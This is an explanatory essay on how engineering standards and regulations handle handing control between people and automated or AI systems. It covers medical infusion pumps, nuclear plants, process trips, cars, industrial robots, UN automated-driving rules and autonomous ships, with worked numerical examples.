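**Fallback.** The machine enters fallback without needing anyone's confirmation when a request goes unanswered or a fault leaves no time for one. A person may also start it, usually with an emergency stop. Fallback can last only as long as it stays safe, which may be indefinitely for a forklift stopped in an aisle but not for an aircraft. The machine should leave fallback only when a person confirms. If nobody comes, it should keep to the safest action available and call somebody else.

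### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as TS 8200, defines terms for states of control and transfers of control. The full document costs 159 Swiss francs, but its definitions and opening clauses are free.

A "controller" is an authorised human or another external agent that controls the system, so the word covers both a nurse and a computer program. ISO/IEC deliberately leave open which of them is in charge. A "control point" is a part of the system's interface where a controller can act, such as a switch. A transfer of control has two parts: "engagement", in which the new controller takes over a set of control points, and "disengagement", in which the old one releases them. Neither part involves using the controls, so a driver who has taken over the wheel has control before turning it.

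When a transfer is split into halves, nobody has control for a moment if the old controller releases first, and both controllers have it for a moment if the new one engages first. ISO/IEC also define an "atomic operation" as one guaranteed to happen completely or not at all. A designer can join the two halves into one such operation to prevent both the gap and the overlap, at least inside the machine.

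According to ISO/IEC, an AI system is controllable if it can present its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or execute instructions, for instance because communication has failed.

Both conditions are about the machine, so meeting them does not ensure that a person can intervene. The driverless forklift in Washington State arguably met them, but a man could not reach the emergency stop. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is covered in a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105.

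If a change of state fails, ISO/IEC suggest that the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. That is sensible when a person has requested something optional. But when the machine has requested a transfer because it can't continue, it has to leave its original state, so the fallback has to be a separate state.

ISO/IEC say in their introduction that a transfer should ideally take place within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. Reasonable limits differ between a car and a power station, so a general document can hardly give figures. Jonathan Earthy, who chairs the ISO subcommittee on the ergonomics of human-system interaction, proposes putting them in performance standards. His slides, *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, assign "acceptable latency" and the authority to decide or override to these standards, which governments might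 make mandatory.

### Handing a drug infusion back to a nurse

Medicine has a more specific standard. IEC 60601-1-10, *Requirements for the development of physiologic closed-loop controllers* (2007, amended 2013 and 2020), covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust a treatment in response. For example, a sensor measures blood pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target, and an actuator, such as an infusion pump, changes the dose. The standard sets requirements for how manufacturers analyse, design and test such controllers, including their alarms, usability and data logging.

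The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers follow this standard, and its own non-binding guidance covers handing back control in detail. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses the IEC's definition of a "fallback mode" as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. In the FDA's example, a sensor is disconnected, so the device warns the user and switches to "open-loop" delivery, in which the drug continues at a preset level, regardless of any measurement. Stopping the drug could harm the patient, so the forklift's fallback of stopping would be wrong here.

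The specification below applies this guidance to a pump that supports blood pressure in intensive care. The numbers are invented and only show how the parts fit together.

| State | Entry condition | Who may start it | Time limit | Confirmation | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Good pressure signal for 60 s; nurse has entered the target, the dose limits and any drug given by hand | Nurse | None | Nurse checks a summary and presses Start | Pump keeps the nurse's last rate |
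| Hand-back requested | Signal poor for 30 s but still usable | Controller | 60 s | Nurse sets a rate and presses Confirm | Fallback |
| Nurse in control | Nurse has set a rate within the dose limits, from any state | Nurse | None | Nurse presses Confirm; pump shows "manual" and the rate | Pump keeps that rate; pressure alarms stay on |
| Fallback | Signal lost for 10 s, controller fault, or request unanswered | Pump | 140 s for a nurse to arrive | None to enter; Confirm to leave | Pump holds a fixed rate; alarm calls a second nurse after 60 s and the emergency team after 100 s |

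In fallback, the rate is fixed at its average over the five minutes before the trouble began. Using the most recent rate would be riskier, because a failing sensor may already have skewed it.

The 140 seconds come from working backwards, as grid engineers do with their "Last Time To Decide". Suppose doctors judge that even a fragile patient can stay on a fixed rate for 300 seconds after the signal is lost. A new dose takes 120 seconds to act, and the nurse needs 30 seconds at the bedside to assess the patient and set the rate, so she must arrive within 150 seconds of the loss. The pump takes ten seconds to confirm the loss before it sounds the alarm, so she has 140 seconds from the alarm to reach the bedside.

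When the clinician arrives, she needs to understand the patient's condition, which Bainbridge thought operators lose track of while a machine is in control. The FDA recommends that the display show the reason for the switch, the amount of drug delivered automatically, the history of vital signs and a way to resolve the problem. If she later returns the pump to automatic, it should prompt her to enter how much drug she gave by hand, because otherwise the controller could exceed the limit on the total dose.

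The FDA also warns that a controller can mask a patient's deterioration. It can keep the patient's pressure steady by giving more and more of the drug, so the pressure alarm that would have alerted the nurse never sounds. The pump should therefore display the trend in the dose as well as the pressure. Under this specification, if the dose reached its upper limit, the pump would sound an alarm but leave the controller running even if nobody responded, because the fallback, a fixed rate, could not come down again if the patient improved.

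### Four errors to exclude

The nurse and the controller can both be in control of the pump at once. For example, the nurse sets 8 millilitres an hour on the keypad while the controller is still sending commands, and a few seconds later the controller changes the rate back. To prevent this, the pump must accept a rate from only one source at a time, and pressing Confirm must switch the source in an atomic operation.

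A transfer can leave neither the human nor the machine in control. For example, the nurse presses a button to take over and the controller stops, but a colleague calls her away before she enters a rate. The specification above prevents this by keeping the controller or the fallback running until she types a rate and presses Confirm.

**A mistaken belief about the mode.** The nurse silences the alarm, sees that the pump is still running, and assumes it is adjusting the dose again, when it is actually in fallback at a fixed rate. Engineers call this mode confusion, and it appears in several accident investigations. A pump that looks the same in two modes makes this mistake likely, and the mistake would count as foreseeable under Guide 51. The FDA recommends that users be able to identify the current mode and notice when it changes. The pump's display should therefore look plainly different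 in fallback, and silencing the alarm should leave the warning on the screen.

**Control passing back and forth.** A loose sensor repeatedly loses its signal for 15 seconds and recovers for 15. If the pump returned to automatic control at every recovery, the dose would change each time and the nurse could never be sure which mode the pump was in. The specification prevents this by allowing only the nurse to restart automatic control, and only after 60 seconds of good signal. The simulator's one-second delay served a similar purpose, but if interruptions last longer than the delay, a delay alone only slows the switching.

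Extra confirmations reduce mode confusion but make the nurse wait longer to act, and the FDA recommends that nothing impede a safe takeover during fallback. The specification therefore requires one Confirm and no password.

### What a proof can cover

A designer can check many of these rules by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the system has a certain property. One common method, model checking, works well when the system is described as a list of states. The designer lists the states and the events that move the system between them, and a program explores every sequence of events the model allows. The program either confirms that the property always holds or produces a sequence that breaks it.

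The infusion pump is small enough for this. A simplified model might have four control states, a signal that is present or absent, a controller that works or doesn't, three possible nurse actions (nothing, Start, Confirm) and a timer that runs from 0 to 60 seconds. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 61 = 2,928 combinations, which a computer can go through almost instantly. The designer could prove, for example, that:

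- the pump never accepts commands from two sources at once;
- every request ends within 60 seconds, either with the nurse in control or in fallback;
- the pump never goes from fallback to automatic unless the nurse presses Start.

The proof covers rare sequences that testing a physical pump could easily miss, such as the signal failing just as the nurse presses Confirm.

The proof holds for the real pump only as far as the model matches it. ISO/IEC warn that designers may not notice every state of an AI system, and that with deep learning unidentified states can always exist, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. A designer who uses a learned controller can still verify the simple switch that determines whether it controls the pump. The patient is harder to model than the controller or the switch, and the IEC cautions that classical methods of software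 validation may not be enough to ensure acceptable risk under all clinical and physiological conditions.

The model represents the nurse only by whether she presses Confirm. The proof covers both possibilities, so it can show that the pump does what its designer intended even if she never comes, but it can't show that she will come, or that she will read the display and choose a sensible rate before pressing the button. If a designer added the assumption that a nurse always arrives within 140 seconds, the program would prove that the patient is never left on the fixed rate for too long, but it would still be uncertain whether a nurse always arrives in that time.

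Evidence for the assumption has to come from watching people. The FDA says that users' behaviour is difficult to predict and that some errors appear only when people use the device in realistic conditions. If a manufacturer relies on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, the FDA asks for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. It also suggests using clinical studies to record how users respond when a device enters fallback.

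For such a test to show with 95% confidence that nurses answer at least 99% of alarms within the limit, they would need to answer all of 299 independent alarms in time, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The result would still apply only to wards with similar staffing, training and workload, and a hospital can change all of these without changing the pump.

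## How engineering standards credit human action

To show that an infusion pump is safe, its designer has to assume something about how reliably nurses answer alarms. Designers of reactors, chemical plants, cars and robots have made similar assumptions for decades, and their standards limit how much they may assume. Engineers say a design gets "credit" for a human action if its safety calculation may count on that action. If the rules allow no credit for the action, the designer has to give the decision to a machine or remove the hazard.

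### The first thirty minutes of a nuclear accident

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops quickly, typically in under 30 minutes. It also expects the plant to stay safe for about 30 minutes without operator action. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives the example of a cooling system with enough water to need no manual action early on.

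The 30 minutes start when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The operators then have to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, may credit their action only after 30 minutes, or later if analysis shows that they need longer. It must also show that the operators will finish before it is too late for the safety system to do its job.

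Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to act, and the safety system must start within 40 minutes. Under the convention, they begin acting at 30 minutes and finish at 35, so the design passes. If the system must start within 25 minutes, the design fails, even though the operators would probably finish at 17. In terms of the time-dependent rule described earlier, the convention sets the operators' chance of success at zero for the first half hour, regardless of their actual chance.

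The 30-minute figure is a judgement about how much equipment to build. ONR acknowledges that nobody derived it from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and says that such an analysis would give a different answer for each event and plant. The figure is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. It is crude, but it prevents a company from using an optimistic estimate of its staff's performance to justify smaller cooling tanks.

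Other nuclear bodies also use 30 minutes, with small differences. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, counts from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from when the operators receive an indication of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR has no 60-minute rule, but when control room staff send someone out to turn a valve, it wants the analysis to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself.

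ONR accepts exceptions where there is little to diagnose. For example, a crane driver is already at the controls, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop, so the driver may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes. The 30-minute convention applies only to the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for in detail. When analysts calculate the overall probability of an accident, they use their best estimate of how long operators take, so the same operator can get no credit in one calculation and some in another.

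ONR also gives operators more authority to start a safety system than to stop one. They may start it early, and they may step in if it fails to work properly, but they should not be able to switch off or turn down a working system while its protection signal is still active. This guards against a confused operator stopping the cooling, while leaving operators free to add protection. But if a faulty sensor keeps the signal active when the plant doesn't need the system, an operator who has correctly worked this out may be unable to stop it.

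American practice has moved towards times worked out for each plant. An earlier edition of the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 set minimum times, for use in design, to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or a machine had to, according to GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards. GlobalSpec notes that these were not intended as a basis for the times in procedures or training. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed in October 2024, covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews plant modifications that change operators' tasks or timing and could significantly affect safety, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one.

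### Alarms and trips in a chemical plant

Process plants rate an operator's reliability with a number taken from a wider system of ratings for automatic protection, which the IEC sets out in its general standard, IEC 61508. A typical protective function is a "trip" that shuts a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail. The levels for functions needed no more than once a year are as follows.

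| Level | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers work out the level for each function from the risk and from how much of it other measures already remove; the IEC does not prescribe one. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new Part 1, keeps 1 in 100,000 as the best figure anyone may claim for a single system of this kind. It also allows a person to be part of a safety-related system but does not cover the human side of the design in detail.

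The process industry applies these ideas through its own standard, IEC 61511, whose current set is IEC's *Functional safety* (2026). The 2016 edition of its first part allows a protective measure that relies on the plant's ordinary control system to reduce risk by a factor of ten at most. Most alarms come through that system, so engineers usually assume that a trained operator who has to answer one fails 1 time in 10, which is at the bottom of SIL 1.

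Even this much credit applies only if the alarm sounds early enough for the operator to notice it, work out what is wrong and act, and for the process to respond. The operator must also know what to do. IEC 62682, the alarm management standard, reserves the word "alarm" for signals that require a timely response. Under its benchmarks, about one alarm per ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, about two is the most that is manageable, and more than ten is a flood. An operator in a flood is unlikely to answer nine alarms out of ten correctly, so a plant that claims the credit should also measure its alarm rate.

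Suppose something goes wrong in a vessel 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 10. If so, an automatic trip should act, and it fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that one pressure sensor feeds both the alarm and the trip, and that a dead sensor accounts for about half of the trip's failures. The sensor then fails 0.5% of the time, and when it does, no alarm sounds and the trip does nothing. When the sensor works, the operator still fails about 9.55% of the time and the rest of the trip about 0.5%, which keeps their overall failure rates at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The probability that both fail is

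0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055.

That is five and a half times the earlier figure of 0.001, although neither the operator nor the trip has become any less reliable.

| Arrangement | Operator fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | 1 in 10 | 10,000 years |
| Separate sensors | 1 in 20 | 20,000 years |
| Shared sensor | 1 in 10 | about 1,800 years |
| Shared sensor | 1 in 20 | about 1,900 years |

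Training that halves operators' failures also halves accidents when the sensors are separate, but it barely reduces them when a sensor is shared, because in most of the remaining accidents the operator never hears an alarm. The result is even worse if the shared sensor also feeds the ordinary pressure control, because its failure can then cause a pressure problem as well as hide it.

A second sensor helps only if it is independent of the first. Both can fail because one technician miscalibrated them, which engineers call a common cause failure. The IEC is adding requirements on common cause failures to the new edition of IEC 61508 Part 2, which covers hardware.

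### Drivers who can be expected to cope

Car makers credit human action by the percentage of drivers who could be expected to avoid harm from a fault. Under ISO 26262, the standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers rate each possible dangerous fault on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure), and how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm (controllability). Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest).

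A fault that makes an electric steering motor pull the wheel to one side at speed could kill, and cars spend much of their time at speed, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. The required level then depends only on how well drivers can control the car when the fault occurs.

| Controllability class | People who can usually avoid harm | Level required here |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
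| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | fewer than 90% | D |

Class C0 covers faults that practically everyone can handle, and these need no integrity level. Each step from C1 to C3 raises the required level by one. Moving from integrity level C to D tightens the target for random hardware failures tenfold, from fewer than one in 10 million hours to fewer than one in 100 million.

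A maker who can show that drivers will cope may therefore build a less reliable steering system. The evidence that they will cope can be weak. ISO's guidance on the 2018 edition accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed as a reasonable basis for C2. With 95% confidence, that result shows only that at least 86% of drivers would succeed, which is below the 90% needed for C2. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 would take 299, the same number as for the nurses and their alarms. Engineers therefore rely on judgement and past experience for much of the scale.

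The ratings also assume a driver who is fit to drive, has a licence and obeys the law, which is fair for someone whose hands are on the wheel. But if the car has been steering itself for an hour, the engineer has to know whether drivers who were not steering can still correct the fault in time. If fewer than 90% can, the fault belongs in C3. A machine that takes over the steering may therefore have to be more reliable, because the driver is a weaker backup.

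### Robots that share a space with people

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, gives human action very little credit. The 2025 edition has one part for robots and another for their installation, and it incorporates an earlier specification on robots that work beside people. It describes applications, rather than robots, as "collaborative", because the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife. Whoever installs the robot has to assess the whole task, including the tool, the workpiece and the places where a person could get trapped.

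The installer can then protect people in several ways. One is to limit the robot's force and pressure so that contact does not injure anyone, with different limits for different parts of the body. Another is to let a worker guide the robot by hand, usually while holding a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position and stops if the worker lets go or clenches it, because a frightened person may do either.

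A further method is to monitor the distance between robot and person and stop the robot before they can touch. The minimum distance adds up how far each of them can travel before the robot is still. As an invented example, take a robot that approaches at 0.5 metres a second, needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake:

- the person walks 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.80 m;
- the robot covers 0.05 m before it brakes and 0.10 m while braking;
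- reaching arms and measurement errors add, say, 0.35 m.

The robot must begin stopping when the person is 1.3 metres away. The calculation uses the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and assumes that the person keeps coming straight at the robot. It gives no credit for seeing the robot, hearing a warning or stepping aside, so a distracted worker gets the same protection as an alert one. The protection depends on the sensors detecting the worker, and the installer has to establish that they do.

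### Less weight on error rates

The IEC's committee on dependability has moved away from the view, suggested by the figure of 1 in 10, that human reliability is a fixed property. *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (2025), the second edition of IEC 62508, puts less emphasis than the 2010 edition on human error and ways of calculating error rates, and more on how an organisation supports people in their tasks. It defines human dependability as the ability of people to do a job as required and when required, with a result that meets agreed expectations.

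The IEC guidance is for managers and engineers in any industry that depends on people working with complex equipment. It covers teams, the workplace and its culture, as well as displays and controls, from a system's first concept to its retirement. The IEC advises designers to reduce opportunities for error and not rely too heavily on workers to act correctly, much as Guide 51 ranks design above instructions. The passage on allocating tasks between humans and machines takes up less than a page, though an annex lists methods for estimating human reliability.

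An engineer calculating an accident rate needs a number, so "good organisational support" can't replace the 0.1. But the guidance does affect how to interpret that number. Like the results of a test of how fast nurses respond, it holds only while staffing and workload stay similar.

### Why machine learning strains these methods

The standards on automatic protection assume that engineers can write down in advance what a function must do and then check that it does. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails at random as parts wear out. "Systematic" failures come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do, and IEC acknowledges that their probability cannot generally be quantified. It instead lists requirements for careful development, and a maker who meets all of them may claim the target failure rate. Even for ordinary software, a figure such as 1 in 100 therefore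 depends partly on trust in the development method.

Machine learning makes that trust harder to justify. ISO and the IEC explain why in technical report TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The training data take the place of a specification. A model that has to detect people near a robot may have no written requirement to detect someone who is kneeling, only a large set of pictures in which some people may kneel. Engineers can add more pictures of people kneeling, but retraining may also change how the model responds to people who are standing, so they cannot check each correction separately. Conditions may also come to differ from the training data, for example when the lighting changes or someone replaces a sensor.

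Suppose a learned model replaced the pressure vessel's trip and failed in 1 of every 100 tests. That figure would hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and the failures might cluster in unusual conditions, which are also the most likely to confuse the operator. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 would then be wrong because, as with the shared sensor, the two failures would not be independent. A second copy of the model would not help, because it would make the same mistakes as the first.

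To sort out what is acceptable, TR 5469 combines two scales. One describes how the AI is used:

- **Levels A1 and A2** cover AI inside a safety-related system, with and without the possibility of automated decisions.
- **Levels B1 and B2** make the same distinction for AI that helps only to develop such a system.
- **Level C** covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
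- **Level D** covers AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

The other scale describes the technology. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. No known methods can do so for Class III, so it is acceptable only at level D. A deep learning model is likely to fall into Class II or III, while the ordinary software that runs it may be Class I.

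The risk at Level C is easy to underestimate because an AI system that adjusts the pressure in the example plant might never touch the alarm or the trip. But if it caused trouble 0.3 times a year, compared with 0.1 for the old controller, there would be three times as many accidents.

ISO and the IEC note in TR 5469 that a person who oversees an AI system sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and may add new risks. In their example, a driver who has not noticed black ice cannot see why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over. They also describe technical supervisors, such as a separate safety system that keeps the AI within fixed limits. One example is an ordinary trip (an automatic safety shutdown) beside an AI controller, which engineers can still rate with the older methods.

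André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, criticised a draft of the report in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the technology classes depend only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, and not on any feature of the technology. They pointed out that the report was written because suitable standards were lacking. They also objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. The published version still defines the classes by compliance with standards. The scheme is useful for recording whether an accepted method exists for a given technology, but an engineer can't use it to find out how risky a new kind of model is.

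TR 5469 is purely informative, but ISO and the IEC are turning its approach into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as requirements in its project record, *Artificial intelligence*. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that helps to design safety functions. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence*. The car industry has its own document on safety and artificial intelligence, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024).

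The work has taken longer than people first expected, according to a conference abstract published by exida, a functional safety company. The abstract also raises the question of whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones are still missing.

The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. On 1 June 2026, the IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, for formal approval, and it planned to close the vote on Part 2 in November. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027, and until then the 2010 edition applies. Under the 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies on its own to Class I technology, but to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440 is finished, it will refer makers who want to use Class II technology in a safety function to requirements still in draft.

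## Rules for automated vehicles, ships and AI systems

Engineering standards limit how far a designer may rely on a person. When a machine drives on a public road or steers a ship, regulators must also decide who that person is, how much time and information they get, what the machine does if they do not respond, and who is responsible throughout. The rules for cars, ships and AI systems differ on these points, partly because the people involved differ. For example, a ship's master is a qualified officer, while a motorist in an automated car may be watching a film.

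### Ten seconds at 130 kilometres an hour

With ordinary driver assistance, the driver stays in charge. Under the UN rules on such systems (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), using one causes "no transfer in the driver's responsibility".

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads while the driver looks away. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, ready to take over.

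When the system detects that it will have to stop driving, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does nothing, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing down in its lane with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing so, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

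At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, or about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 163 metres. If the driver never responds and the car holds its speed for ten seconds before braking, it travels about 524 metres between the demand and standstill.

The ten-second rule limits how soon the system may stop waiting for the driver to take over, but it doesn't guarantee ten seconds of clear road. For an event that the system can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the system to issue its demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, which in this example means at least 524 metres ahead. But if the sensors detect an unexpected lane closure 250 metres away, a car at full speed reaches it in about seven seconds. The car then has to slow down or stop by itself, because the driver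 may still be looking up from the film.

The regulation also sets times for checking that the driver is available. The system checks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two kinds of sign have appeared in the last 30 seconds. It must then give a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. If a driver lost consciousness and the system used all the time allowed, the manoeuvre could start 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds after the driver's last signs of availability, when a car travelling at 130 km/h would have gone nearly two kilometres.

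All these figures are easy to check on a test track. Experiments are needed to find out whether ten seconds is long enough for real drivers.

### The UN texts approved in June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task under stated conditions. The texts have largely the same technical requirements but differ in legal force.

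Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It was adopted on 24 June, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the regulation is a template with no binding force until a country writes it into its own law. A country that voted for it must put it through its national rule-making process but may still decide against it. China told the UN working party in January that its national rules would follow the draft and add more detailed provisions. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had asked for public comments on the draft, partly to consider how it might relate to future American rules, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

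UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. A regulation binds the countries that apply it. Regulation 185 is still a draft, although it passed a vote in June and several accounts already describe it as adopted. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound when it takes effect.

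### Handing the car to a fallback user

Both UN texts divide automated driving into two types, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. One type relies on a "fallback user", a person who resumes driving on request, and the other operates without one.

Before a system hands control to a fallback user, it must verify that the user is ready. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state, usually a stop. One sign of readiness is where the user is looking. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), worded this as gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task. A camera can check where the user is looking but not whether they have understood what is there.

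The handover itself is less settled. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online tracker of vehicle rules, describes. They pointed out that the approved text does not clearly define when a handover requested by the system begins. In their version an early notice to get ready would not count as the beginning. From the true beginning, the car would have to:

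- switch off films and other activities that it allows only during automated driving;
- warn the user by sight and by sound or vibration, and more strongly if the user is slow to re-engage;
- check that the user is in a position to operate the controls and has responded appropriately;
- reduce its own control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the car starts to move unsafely;
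- end the handover and go to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out.

The last item would settle what happens when the user does not respond or responds badly. The available time depends on the situation, and the proposals give no figure like the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

The gradual reduction would turn a handover from traded control into a brief period of shared control. That should prevent the gap in control that occurs when a machine disengages all at once. But the driver and the car could push the wheel in opposite directions, as in the Delft simulator.

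Another proposal concerns a user who asks for control when the system has not requested a handover. In a car that needs no fallback user, the passenger might be drunk or not know how to drive. The five sponsors think readers could take the approved text to mean that the car must begin a handover whenever a user requests one. They would let the car begin one only if it can assess the user as available to drive. The car would then have the authority to refuse the request, for the same reason that the law prohibits drunk driving.

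If a police officer waves an automated car off the road, one acceptable response may be to give control to the fallback user, according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. That is sensible if the car cannot interpret the officer's signals, but the user must then make sense of an unusual situation at short notice, which is the pattern Bainbridge described in 1983.

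### Where the car stops

A car that stops in the fast lane is a hazard, unlike a forklift that stops in an aisle, so choosing where to stop is a safety decision. SAE, an association of automotive engineers, proposed clarifying that both types of system must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the conditions they are designed for, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

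The reporting duties leave a gap here. A manufacturer must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. In another paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that the text requires no report under this heading if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place, a term the text does not define. The text also requires no report under this heading if a conflict with other traffic occurs on the way to the stop. In July the experts writing the official guidance postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision. Until they return to it, regulators may receive records in which a stop in a live lane appears successful.

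Someone also has to get the car moving again. *Automated vehicles* covers this under European, German and Swiss rules, and much of *Automated vehicles* (2026) is about the tasks of a remote intervention operator. The British delegation to the UN group has sorted remote support into four kinds: disabling the automated system, observing a fleet, giving information to a system that keeps driving, and driving the vehicle remotely. It suggested that new requirements may have to cover what the vehicle does when the remote support it expects doesn't come. A remote helper can fail to respond, just as a sleeping driver can, and a lost connection would cut off many cars from their helpers at once.

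### A case for safety instead of a test

The UN texts of 2026 contain few tests with a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods. A car's safety case, like a nuclear plant's, sets out claims, reasons and evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and an authority or another assessor reviews the case.

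The main claim is that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Guidance under discussion in July would have manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do. A manufacturer therefore has some influence over the standard its own car must meet, and an assessor must be able to recognise a weak comparison.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) separates requirements that a system can pass or fail in a test from "soft" ones, which have no strict metric. One soft requirement is that the system should aim for stable motion within its lane so as not to confuse other road users. For such requirements, the manufacturer instead demonstrates how the system behaves in relevant scenarios. Britain has also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some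 assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

Two features of the texts make a safety case more dependable. First, the texts assume that the software will not learn on the road in ways that change how the car drives (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), so the approved system stays the same until the manufacturer updates it. Second, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting performance after sale (UN News, 2026), which should expose some mistaken claims in the safety case.

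Monitoring can start before any crash occurs. The European Commission presented research on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure of the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100. That is accurate enough to spot a trend across a fleet, but not to judge a single handover.

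A new UN group plans to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. It decides by consensus, so the five sponsors will need to persuade the rest of the group.

### One human master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". Countries will gain experience with it before IMO adopts a binding version, which is expected by 1 July 2030 and would enter into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

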